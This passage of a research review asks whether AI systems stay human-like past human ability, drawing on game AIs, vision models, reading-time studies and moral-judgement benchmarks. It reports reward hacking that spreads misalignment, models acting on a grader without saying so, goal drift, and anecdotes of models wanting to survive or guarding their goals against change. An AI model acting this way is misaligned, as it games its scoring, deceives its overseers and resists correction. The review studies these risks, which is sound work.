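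Reward hacking, meaning cheating the scoring process instead of doing the task, makes the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues found that training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised the grader's influence on its coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points, averaged over the tests that set the grader against another party. For Kimi K2.5, the increase was only from 2 to 15 points. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models trained on open reward hacking misbehaved more in situations unlike their training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect outside a company's own training systems, including in a small Olmo model.

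Such results can be explained in two ways. Cheating may teach a model to pursue the score, which then leads it to misbehave in other situations. Or a model that finds itself cheating may take on the character of a cheat, as in emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting, which asks the model to cheat so that cheating no longer implies bad character, reduces the misbehaviour but doesn't eliminate it. This is consistent with both processes occurring. Only the first moves the model away from human behaviour, because the second makes it more like people who behave badly.

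### When reasoning stops reading like human writing

Current models write out private reasoning before they answer, and RL often scores only the answer, so the score does nothing to keep the reasoning in ordinary language. Under the KL formula, two pieces of reasoning that lead to equally good answers keep their original relative probabilities, which favours normal prose. But clipped or peculiar wording can spread if it helps the model reach better answers or merely happens to accompany them.

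*Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026) tracked recurring patterns in the internal activity of models learning Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another. During training, the models switched languages and produced degenerate text, but they also showed more intelligible habits such as role-playing. This shows that models can lose surface features of human language during reinforcement learning (RL), even on a task that consists largely of talking, though one game can't establish how common this is.

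Readable reasoning can also leave out part of what drives a model's decisions. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also report Anthropic's finding that, in around 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected awareness of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned one. Such reasoning may read like a person thinking aloud, but that is poor evidence that the disposition behind it is still human-like.

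### Does the comfort from imitation fade?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that learns the way brains do, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that the good conduct of today's models is real but offers little reassurance about later ones. In pretraining, a model that observes people writing something learns to write it too. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because nothing in a brain works that way. Someone who watches another person queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some. An AI that learned purely by reinforcement learning would likewise treat everything about people, including their feelings, as facts that might be useful.

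Byrnes divides a model's behaviour into three kinds. Some of it is nice and stays nice, some is nice only until there is an opportunity for betrayal, and the rest is incoherent or grumpy. Human text contains far more of the first kind than the second, because people who behave kindly usually aren't plotting. Training on human approval removes most of the incoherent behaviour but leaves the ratio between the first two kinds roughly unchanged, since they look the same to the person giving approval. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers selects for success by any means, which Byrnes expects to shift the ratio towards the second kind. He suggests thinking of this as an exchange rate, with developers giving up trustworthiness in return for competence.

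Byrnes thinks imitation currently explains about 99% of what makes language models competent. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities for a correct answer to a hard mathematical question. The probability is 10⁻⁵⁰ for a network with random settings, and rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after RL on checkable answers. Pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in this increase, or about 95%. Its share is smaller for answers that people hardly ever produce. If pretraining had raised the probability only to 10⁻²⁰, it would have supplied about 61% of the increase, and later training would have had to supply the rest.

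The share of computing power used for RL would help test this argument, but AI companies rarely publish it. Indirect evidence suggests that RL matters a great deal. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training and more RL. Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret. Byrnes points out that RL uses most of its computing power to generate attempts and makes relatively few updates to the network, so its share of computing power may not match its influence on the model.

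The evidence about how RL spreads traits is the best reply to Byrnes. The effect on honesty depends on whether dishonest attempts score better, so even a large amount of RL could leave honesty largely intact if cheating never raises the score. Byrnes agrees that fixing faulty tasks would improve the exchange rate, but he doubts that it can reach zero. Developers can also reward good conduct directly, as Kutasov and colleagues did in the RL that followed training on their documents and stories. But a grader can reward only the honesty it can detect, and honesty becomes harder to detect as the work gets further beyond what people can check.

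His three-way division is also only an illustration, and nobody knows the ratio for any real model. The o3 results suggest that the trade-off can be poor, and the Olmo results suggest that it isn't always. Outside researchers could continue the RL from Olmo's published checkpoints with different tasks and see which, if any, produce a reward-seeker.

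## Whether systems become less human-like as they pass human performance

Researchers can't yet track how honesty changes as language models pass human ability, because honesty is hard to measure and there are few broad tasks on which the models are clearly superhuman. In games, vision and reading, however, they have measured both skill and similarity to people for years. In vision and reading, similarity first rose with skill and then declined. In games, it depended largely on whether something in the training kept pushing the system towards human play.

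### Learning Go and chess without people

The usual measure of human-likeness in games is move-matching accuracy, the fraction of positions in which a system correctly predicts the move a human made. Zhang and colleagues used it for their chess network Allie. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared two networks of the same design. One learned to predict moves in human games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, a method that its developer, DeepMind (2017), described as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". On professional games, the human-trained network matched 54.3% of moves and AlphaGo Zero matched 49.0%, although AlphaGo Zero was a much stronger player.

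A gap of five percentage points is small for a network that had never seen a human game. However, the other network had learned from amateurs, which may have lowered its score on professional games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days instead of three, matched 51.3% of professional moves, so more self-play didn't steadily make the system less human-like. Strong players, human or not, presumably find many of the same good moves. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favour variations that nobody had known. It also learned ladders only late in training, whereas people learn this capturing pattern as beginners.

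*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the internal activity of AlphaZero, a system that taught itself chess. AlphaZero therefore developed human-like concepts without getting them from people. Similarly, reinforcement learning could produce some of a language model's good habits even without human text, if those habits are useful enough.

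AlphaZero also seems to have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from worse alternatives. They kept the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games. Fewer than 2% of the patterns met both criteria. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles.

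Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero gives up its queen for two less valuable pieces and continues developing its position. A grandmaster called a related idea "not natural". The results suggest that people can follow some of a superhuman system's ideas, but the study had no comparison group, the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves, and Schut and colleagues had selected the concepts for being teachable.

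### Pulling a system back towards human play

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess engine whose first versions each imitated people at one rating level. Maia matched human moves much better than earlier engines did. The weakest versions played better than the people they imitated, because averaging over many players removed some individual mistakes, but the strongest versions played worse than the people they imitated.

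Search would make such a network stronger, as it did Allie, but it might make its play less human. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore used the imitating network to pull the search towards moves people would make, much as a KL penalty does in RL. The table shows the percentage of human moves the system predicted correctly.

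| Players | Imitation alone | With search, best pull | With search, weakest pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With some settings, the system won over 90% of its games against the imitating network and also predicted people better. Search improved predictions most for the stronger chess players, probably because they plan further ahead. Up to a point, more search made the system more like a good human player. When the pull toward imitation was too weak, the system became less human-like than the imitating network.

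Jacob and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a version of Diplomacy where players can't talk and have to cooperate through their moves. Search with a fairly strong pull kept the imitator's accuracy and scored 1.4 times as high. Search with a weak pull scored slightly higher than search with no pull, and its play was more human-like. Two agents trained by RL without a pull matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

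Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then built the pull toward human play into RL itself. They tracked how well several agents predicted human orders during training. An agent that began as a human imitator but had no continuing pull drifted away from human play, and so did one that began from random settings. Their agent, Diplodocus, kept a fixed human imitator as its reference throughout training, and one version improved its score considerably while still predicting people well. This is probably the closest parallel in games to RL on a language model, and it suggests that starting from human behavior may not be enough to keep a system human-like.

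In a tournament of 200 Diplomacy games, each with six people and one AI agent, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA, an agent trained purely by self-play, ranked 32nd, although the same method had reached superhuman level in a two-player version of the game. The margins of error were wide, and the results suggest that Diplodocus played at an expert level but don't clearly show that it was superhuman.

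Human-like play was useful in the tournament because the other players were human. Bakhtin and colleagues note that an agent that invented its own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English. DORA does very well with copies of itself but badly with almost everyone else. Keeping human conventions is therefore useful for a language model that works mainly with people, but would be less useful for one that works mainly with its own copies.

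### Superhuman programs with inhuman weaknesses

Average measures of skill and similarity can miss a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their main attack leads KataGo to leave a large ring-shaped group of its stones open to capture. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The attacking program loses to amateurs. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

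People can easily teach novices to defend against the attack, so it should have been easy to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training. A newly trained attacker still won 56% of games with a larger ring, even against a version that searched 65,536 positions per move.
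- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games.
- They replaced the type of neural network, and the new program still lost to ring attacks.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never have to correct how it judges such groups. The weakness persisted at a high level of skill, but this doesn't mean that skill created it. Dispositions are difficult to test because a model could act like a decent person in almost every test and still have a failing that no person has, in a situation nobody thought to include.

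### Vision beyond human accuracy

Early image-recognition networks became more human-like as they improved, even in the mistakes they made. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found that this trend has since reversed. The researchers first used a public benchmark that measures how well a network's internal activity predicts the responses of neurons in an object-recognition area of monkeys' brains. The match improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. At that point, the best networks explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks explained less.

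The researchers then tested hundreds of networks against newer recordings and human accuracy scores. About 30% of the networks were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the monkey neurons no better than a small network from 2019. Because only four networks exceeded human accuracy, the downward trend comes mostly from networks that hadn't, so the decline does not start at human accuracy.

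A third test compared which parts of a picture people and networks use to recognise an object. Participants in an online game marked the parts that helped them, and the researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The network that matched people best had been trained to resist deliberately misleading images, and it captured about half the variation in the human maps. Similarity dropped sharply among more accurate networks, which relied more on features such as background textures. Clues such as watermarks can help a network classify a photograph even though few people would use them to recognise what it shows.

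Linsley and colleagues also report that training can reverse the change. Their method, Harmonization, trains a network to classify pictures correctly and to rely on the same parts of them as people do. Although the added training data consisted of maps of the parts people rely on, the resulting networks also reacted to misleading images in a more human-like way and matched the monkey neurons better. The researchers don't expect simply adding more internet data to have the same effect.

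### Language models as readers

People tend to read unexpected words more slowly, so researchers can compare a person's reading time for each word with a model's surprisal, the −log p that pretraining minimises. Early studies found that models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite within both the GPT-Neo family (five models) and the OPT family (eight models). The larger models particularly underestimated how long people spend on names, which Oh and Schuler attribute to memorised text. For example, a reader may pause at the name of a minor official that appears many times in a large model's training data.

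The amount of training text seems to matter most. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) compared models at different stages of training and found that most predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens. That is roughly 1.5 billion words, or 34 years of reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute. Even the small models that Tice and colleagues trained on stories about AI had about 250 times as much training text.

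The decline has continued in later work. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that reading times are best predicted by models that behave like n-gram models, which predict each word from only the few words before it. It also describes evidence that simple word frequencies improve predictions of reading times more when the language model is more powerful.

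Even without reinforcement learning, a model trained only to imitate human text can come to work less like a person, because it can get better at predicting text by remembering far more than any reader could.

### Moral judgements as models grow

Larger models have generally given answers to moral questions that are closer to people's. *MoCa* (2023) compared models' responses to short stories about morality and causation with 5,150 human responses, and found that larger models and models trained on human feedback agreed more with people. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, found the same trend among open models, with exceptions within some model families.

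Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and about a trillion parameters. Each question describes a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone and asks whom it should spare. The scenarios vary nine factors, such as age, number of people, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much a change shifts the model's choices on average, and compared this with the same figure from 40 million human decisions. If mᵢ and hᵢ are the model's and people's figures for factor i, the overall distance is

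D = √(Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²)

This distance shrank in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained about half the variation in distance between models. Models that reason before answering were also closer to people than those that don't, and this difference was greater among small models.

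These results show the effect of model size but can't show what happens above human level, because the test defines a good answer as one that matches people's. The models tested were versions post-trained as assistants, where those were available, which makes it hard to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. The human figures are averages, mostly from Western countries. A larger model might come closer to that average than most individuals do, for the same reason that a chess model can average out the mistakes of the players it was trained on.

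### From similar behaviour to similar motives

A model could give the usual human answer about a car crash because it has something like human concern for the victims, or because it has learned which answers people approve of. Move-matching accuracy also doesn't reveal the motives behind a choice. AlphaGo Zero and a professional Go player both play to win, even when they choose different moves.

Diplodocus uses its knowledge of human behaviour to plan, but only partly follows that behaviour in its own play. When it plans, it assumes that each player, including itself, may stay very close to human habits or depart from them to score more. It then chooses most of its own moves using the weakest preference for human-like play in that range. This is reasonable in a board game, where an agent should understand its opponents without copying their mistakes. But an AI could also understand human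 honesty and expect it from others without being bound by it.

In Diplomacy and vision, researchers kept systems human-like by continually comparing them with people during training. This approach may carry over to dispositions. For example, a similar comparison during RL might help a language model keep its promises. The researchers could make these comparisons because they had many human moves to copy, and because people can point to the part of a photograph that shows a bird. There is no such human data for decisions beyond any person's ability, and the Diplomacy agents that stayed close to people reached only expert level.

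## Whether human values give answers about situations no human has faced

An AI far more capable than people might have to make decisions that no person has faced. It could extend human values to those decisions in a way that people would consider a mistake. But human values might also not determine an answer, in which case there would be no correct one.

An AI system could misapply human values in a new situation even where people would largely agree on the answer. Suppose a candidate makes a million copies of his own mind the night before an election. A model in charge of voter registration applies the rule that every adult mind gets a vote, and adds all the copies to the roll. Nearly everyone would say that the model had misunderstood what elections are for, even though no electoral law mentions copies. Better training could in principle correct this.

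Human values may give no answer about whether to redesign human desires. Suppose an AI offers lonely people a treatment that removes their wish for company. Many would refuse beforehand because they want to have friends, not to stop wanting them. Anyone who had the treatment would be content afterwards and glad they had done it. We usually find out whether a change is good for someone by asking them, but here the answer depends on when we ask. If nothing in people's existing values decides which answer counts, even an AI that imitated people perfectly would have no answer to imitate.

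### Standards that agree in ordinary life

Scott Alexander's blog post *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (2018) explains how people can share a value and still disagree about extreme cases. Scandinavian countries rank as the happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are. A child learns the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, which don't show which of these three things the word refers to. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness without noticing that their concepts of it differ slightly.

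Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Almost every moral system condemns stealing from the poor, because people judge moral systems partly by whether they get such cases right. But taken to extremes, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might have everyone sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

The statistics behind his title are less alarming than these examples. If two standards, each measured in standard deviations above its average, follow the usual bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.9, an option's expected score on the second is 0.9 times its score on the first. An option that scores 2 on the first will on average score 1.8 on the second, and one that scores 6 will on average score 5.4. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.6, so the best option by one standard will often not be the best by the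 other. But the expected score on the second standard still rises. Individual options scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so an option that scores 6 on the first is almost certain to score at least 4 on the second. Someone who pursued only the first standard would still do extremely well by the second.

A catastrophe therefore requires a further premise, for example that the relation itself breaks down at extremes. Alexander seems to have noticed this, since he doubts near the end of his post that tails are the right metaphor. From a religious point of view, turning the universe into euphoric nervous tissue is an abomination rather than the second-best outcome. He suggests instead a map of the Bay Area's trains, where several lines share a track as far as West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the region.

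The best argument for this premise is that different standards for what is good agree in ordinary life for particular reasons, and new technology can remove those reasons. People get much of their pleasure from friends, food and work that goes well, so pleasure usually comes with other good things. A device that directly stimulated the brain's pleasure circuits would give people pleasure without those other things, and no amount of data from before its invention would show what would happen next.

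A made-up example shows how a high correlation can hide the danger. Suppose each community has resources w and spends a share s on enjoyment and the rest on learning, so it gets ws of enjoyment and w(1 − s) of learning. If w varies evenly from 1 to 10 but s only from 42% to 58%, the two have a correlation of about 0.9, because richer communities have more of both. An AI that maximises only enjoyment, and can choose any share, sets s to 100%. In a community with w = 10 and an even split, enjoyment then rises from 5 to 10 and learning falls from 5 to zero. The correlation depended on s staying near 50%, a limit the AI could remove. The example doesn't show how hard a real AI would push on one standard, which is a separate question about how fragile values are under strong optimisation.

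Alexander illustrates this limit with utilitarianism, which works well enough while creating and destroying people is hard. Once it is easy, the theory splits into a version that favours creating as many happy people as possible and one that favours creating none, and he finds both awful. His own moral sense tells him to follow several moral theories at once, which is impossible in situations where they conflict.

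The blogger Alexey Guzey objects in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* that positive emotion and meaning conflict everywhere, because the most meaningful lives involve a constant struggle against adversity. If he is right, happiness is a poor example of standards that agree in ordinary life, but the problem remains, because the standards already conflict there.

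One commenter on *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* proposed acting cautiously by collecting many value systems that roughly agree about ordinary life and choosing the option whose lowest score among them is highest. In the example above, this gives an even split, with 5 of each. Dearnaley's *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents* similarly proposes that an AI use a pessimistic estimate of value that falls as a situation becomes less familiar. Both methods would probably avoid the worst outcomes, but they would also reject many real improvements. The commenter's method also fails to protect any values that aren't on the list.

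### When a better theory discards the concepts

Values can also lose their meaning when an agent learns that the world doesn't contain the things it valued. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis (an ontology is an agent's model of what exists). He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, its goal refers to something that may no longer appear in its model.

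De Blanc proposes translating the old values into the new model. For each state s in the new model, the translation φ gives a probability for each state t in the old one. The new state's value is the average of the old values:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

To find φ, a program searches for translations in both directions between the two models. It should get nearly the same prediction whether it predicts an action's effect within either model or translates the state into the other model, predicts the effect there, and translates the result back. The program measures the mismatch with KL divergence.

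He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new right end to the old one, so the agent still wants to stand there. The program matched the new middle position to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half. If the agent had wanted to stand second from the left, it would have given the new second position full value and the middle one about half.

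The value of one half follows from de Blanc's definition of a good translation. Another reasonable definition might give a different number, and the original goal doesn't determine which is correct. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

This problem may be smaller for language models, since nobody defines their goals in terms of atoms. Dearnaley points out that they can already translate between human concepts and their own internal ones, so a user can ask for as much diamond as possible without specifying what diamond is. But a model can only translate a concept that still refers to something. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, asked what a robot "actually wants" if it dislikes blue cells on a two-dimensional grid and the world isn't a grid. A commenter on Alexander's post applied this to people: someone might care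 about the total amount of happiness in the universe, and there might be no such quantity.

### Asking what people would want on reflection

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai doubts that people could reliably decide each new case as it arises. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason to think human values are different. Even an AI that wanted to help could cause such a failure by giving people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. The people checking the AI's decisions would then also be judging situations unlike those that shaped their values.

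Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, tries to avoid this by relying on improved versions of people. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed and hold back where they conflicted. In the loneliness example, the AI would work out what people would think of the treatment if they fully understood life with and without it.

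Asking what someone would want if they knew more works best when they have simply made a factual mistake. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, describes a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a simple robot without feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness, and we can reasonably say that this is what he wanted all along. But Carlsmith doubts that reflection leads to a single answer when a person's values are vague or conflict.

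Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, which might require a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world is patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It says the patterns probably aren't conscious, and it can't explain their appeal to the present Carlsmith. It also warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The being may have discovered something precious, or its values may have become alien to his as it gained information.

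A person can't tell whether a change in his values is insight or brainwashing by checking which self, earlier or later, has more information. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist would call this effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight after being converted. A procedure for idealising people's values must either include the novel or leave it out. People's present values may be too vague or confused to settle that choice, and using their idealised values would be circular, because those values depend on the procedure.

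Reflection could still be useful. Every sensible way of reflecting might lead to some of the same conclusions, and an AI could act on those alone. But if Carlsmith is right, there is no single set of "true" human values for even an unlimited intelligence to find.

### Extending concepts as people do

People have dealt with many new situations. Doctors identified death by the absence of heartbeat and breathing until ventilators could keep both going in a patient whose brain had stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a definition based on the brain, and most countries eventually adopted something like it. Philosophers still argue about whether it is correct, but hospitals can use it. But people had decades to work this out, and only one part of the concept had changed. An AI that introduced a hundred such changes in a year would leave them much less time for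 each.

In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith gives another reason not to worry about every unclear case, which is that the features that make a case unclear often make it less important. Someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive, because even if it is, it lacks most of what makes other living things valuable. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and an AI with a somewhat inhuman idea of honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", might be too.

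Carlsmith mainly argues that AIs will still have to extend many human concepts, and that they should do it in a human-like way. Philosophers test a definition of knowledge or right action against unusual cases, then revise the definition or their judgement of the case until the two fit. Carlsmith compares this to a model generalising beyond its training data. Some questions, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, may have no objectively correct answer. People may still want an AI to reach its answer the way they would, simply because that way is theirs. Teaching this would be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics, where any intelligent species might reach the same results.

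He expects very capable models to know how people would extend a concept, so he worries more about whether they will be disposed to extend it the same way. Pretraining should help with the knowledge, because human text contains centuries of court rulings and arguments about hard cases. The disposition is harder to train, because no experiment shows whether an ethical judgement was right, whereas researchers can grade forecasts against what happens.

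Carlsmith doesn't think most of this is urgent. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives, and when it is unsure, it can often ask. His most important exception is manipulation. An AI might be able to predict which true facts, in which order, would bring a particular person to almost any conclusion. Between people, telling someone true and relevant facts is normally honest persuasion, because no one can predict the effect that precisely. The AI therefore needs a concept of manipulation that covers a power no person has had. It can't safely ask the user to settle the question either, because its wording might determine the answer.

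### A model that thinks about its own goals

New situations can come from a model's own thinking as well as from the world. Seth Herd, who studies how AI agents might change their goals, argues in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) that capable agents will probably reason about what they ultimately want, and that nobody can predict what they will conclude.

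Herd imagines a future Claude that is kind, honest and good at long tasks. To finish such a task, it has to keep asking what each step is for. After sorting some product reviews, for example, it recalls that the sorting was part of a product evaluation the user requested, and it usually then hands over the results. But the same habit could lead it to ask why it does what users request. If a model asked this after only one task in 100,000, and handled ten million tasks a day, it would ask a hundred times a day. This matters little unless the agent has some form of memory that lets its conclusions affect later behaviour, which Herd expects such agents to have.

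People often think about their goals by imagining unusual cases, such as everyone acting as they do. They rarely ask what they would do if they ran the world, because they never will. That question could seem more relevant to a powerful AI, but its training would contain few reliable examples of good answers. Herd thinks it might conclude that its goal is to be helpful in the way its developers intended, or that harmlessness matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. It might then try to stop its future selves from reinterpreting its goals, which would make its conclusion harder to change, whether it was good or bad.

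There are several objections. A kind model may choose kind goals however long it reflects, as decent people usually do. Training on long tasks rewards it for sticking to the goal it was given. Developers can monitor its written reasoning, and the model may not care enough about having consistent goals to look for any. Herd thinks each of these will help somewhat, but that none is reliable enough. Training on long tasks, for example, teaches a model to pursue its current goal until the task ends, which is different from having one goal it would never revise.

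The first objection seems strongest for a model with human-anchored dispositions, because human text also contains examples of how people reflect. But people do reason themselves out of their principles, and an AI that reflects as people do could too. Carlsmith mentions an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that other things matter more, and begins to deceive people.

There is little evidence either way. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiments that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its goals at length. The closest study, from 2024, tested whether GPT-4-era models could move sensibly between a subgoal and the larger goal it served. Herd also mentions long conversations in which GPT-4o began claiming to be conscious and to want to survive, and a session of his own in which Claude Opus 4.1 raised the idea of preventing its future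 self from reinterpreting its goals. These anecdotes are weak evidence, since GPT-4o may have been playing a familiar science-fiction character. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' beliefs can shift as a conversation grows, but some of its tests involved trying to argue models out of their positions on moral dilemmas, which is outside pressure rather than reflection.

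### Experiments on moral extrapolation

History offers a partial test, because later generations did face situations that earlier ones had not. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) further trained copies of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st. They described each copy's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews. In one challenge, a model learned from the preferences of one century after another and scored higher the closer its values came to those of later centuries.

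They compared following each century's preferences with projecting the trend forward, either in a straight line or along a curve. They trained on preferences in two standard ways, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table shows the better of two variants in each case.

| Method | Score with RLHF | Score with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Follow current values | 23.3 | 31.7 |
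| Project a straight line | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Project a curve | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Projecting values forward helped with RLHF but not with DPO, where following current values gave the highest score in the table. Straight-line projection was not the best method in any of the three challenges. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and say that the models had a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Llama 3 was also trained on modern text before its historical training, so even the 13th-century copy had already been exposed to the abolition of slavery. The score counts movement towards later values as progress, so a high score would show that a model can predict moral change without showing that the change was right.

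Models trained only on old text avoid the problem of modern knowledge. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, measured how surprising later historical events were to Talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text. Researchers could similarly test whether arguments can lead Talkie to accept moral views that became common only later. So far, they have used such models mainly to show people the past. In an experiment with 240 participants, *Time Machine Experiments* found that talking to a model trained on pre-1930 text made people less inclined to think the past was more moral than the present. However, written records are a biased sample of how people behaved, as *Chronologic* (2026) points out, so a model trained on them doesn't fairly represent its period.

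Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested models on new dilemmas in *Discerning What Matters*. They first had six models and members of the public analyse 12 published moral scenarios, then asked 590 people which of two analyses was better. The models did at least as well as the public on every measure. They then wrote 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded words and mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score implies that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time, down from about 53% on the published scenarios. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

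The models in that study are now old, and the human answers were the best of several. More importantly, the scenarios were new only in that nobody had published them. They described ordinary problems between people, so the results suggest that a model can miss what matters even in familiar situations.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They used a benchmark in which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Three frontier models scored 68–72% against these lists when they wrote free-form analyses. When asked to write lists instead, the models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points and added many others. But Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, covered 81%. If such a small model can list most of the relevant considerations, listing them is probably easier than weighing them, and the test is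 weaker evidence of how well a model does the latter.

Models can also propose options that people miss. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), models and people proposed ways out of dilemmas that offered only two choices. GPT-5's proposals scored 91.0 for moral novelty, and people's scored 66.5. This ability could help in situations with no precedent, although people wouldn't necessarily accept a novel proposal after thinking about it.

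Training can make how a model extends values to new situations more definite. *MoralReason* (2025) trained models to reason as utilitarians or as deontologists, who judge actions by rules and duties, and then tested them on unfamiliar scenarios. Scores for agreement with the chosen theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. So a model can apply a theory to new cases, but someone has to choose the theory first, and these two are among the theories Alexander expects to diverge at the extremes.

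When there is no human answer to compare with, researchers can at least check whether a model's values are consistent with one another. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions like this one instead of by similarity to people. Such a test could expose a model that imitates moral reasoning without any stable commitments. But a consistent utilitarian and a consistent deontologist could both pass, so the test wouldn't help us choose between them.

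## Whether a superhuman AI needs human-like values to be safe

If human values don't determine what to do in some new situations, an AI whose safety depends on extending those values perfectly might never be safe. An AI that reliably left people in control wouldn't need to extend them perfectly to be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods will produce neither kind of AI, and they expect human extinction as a result.

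### The argument from strange drives

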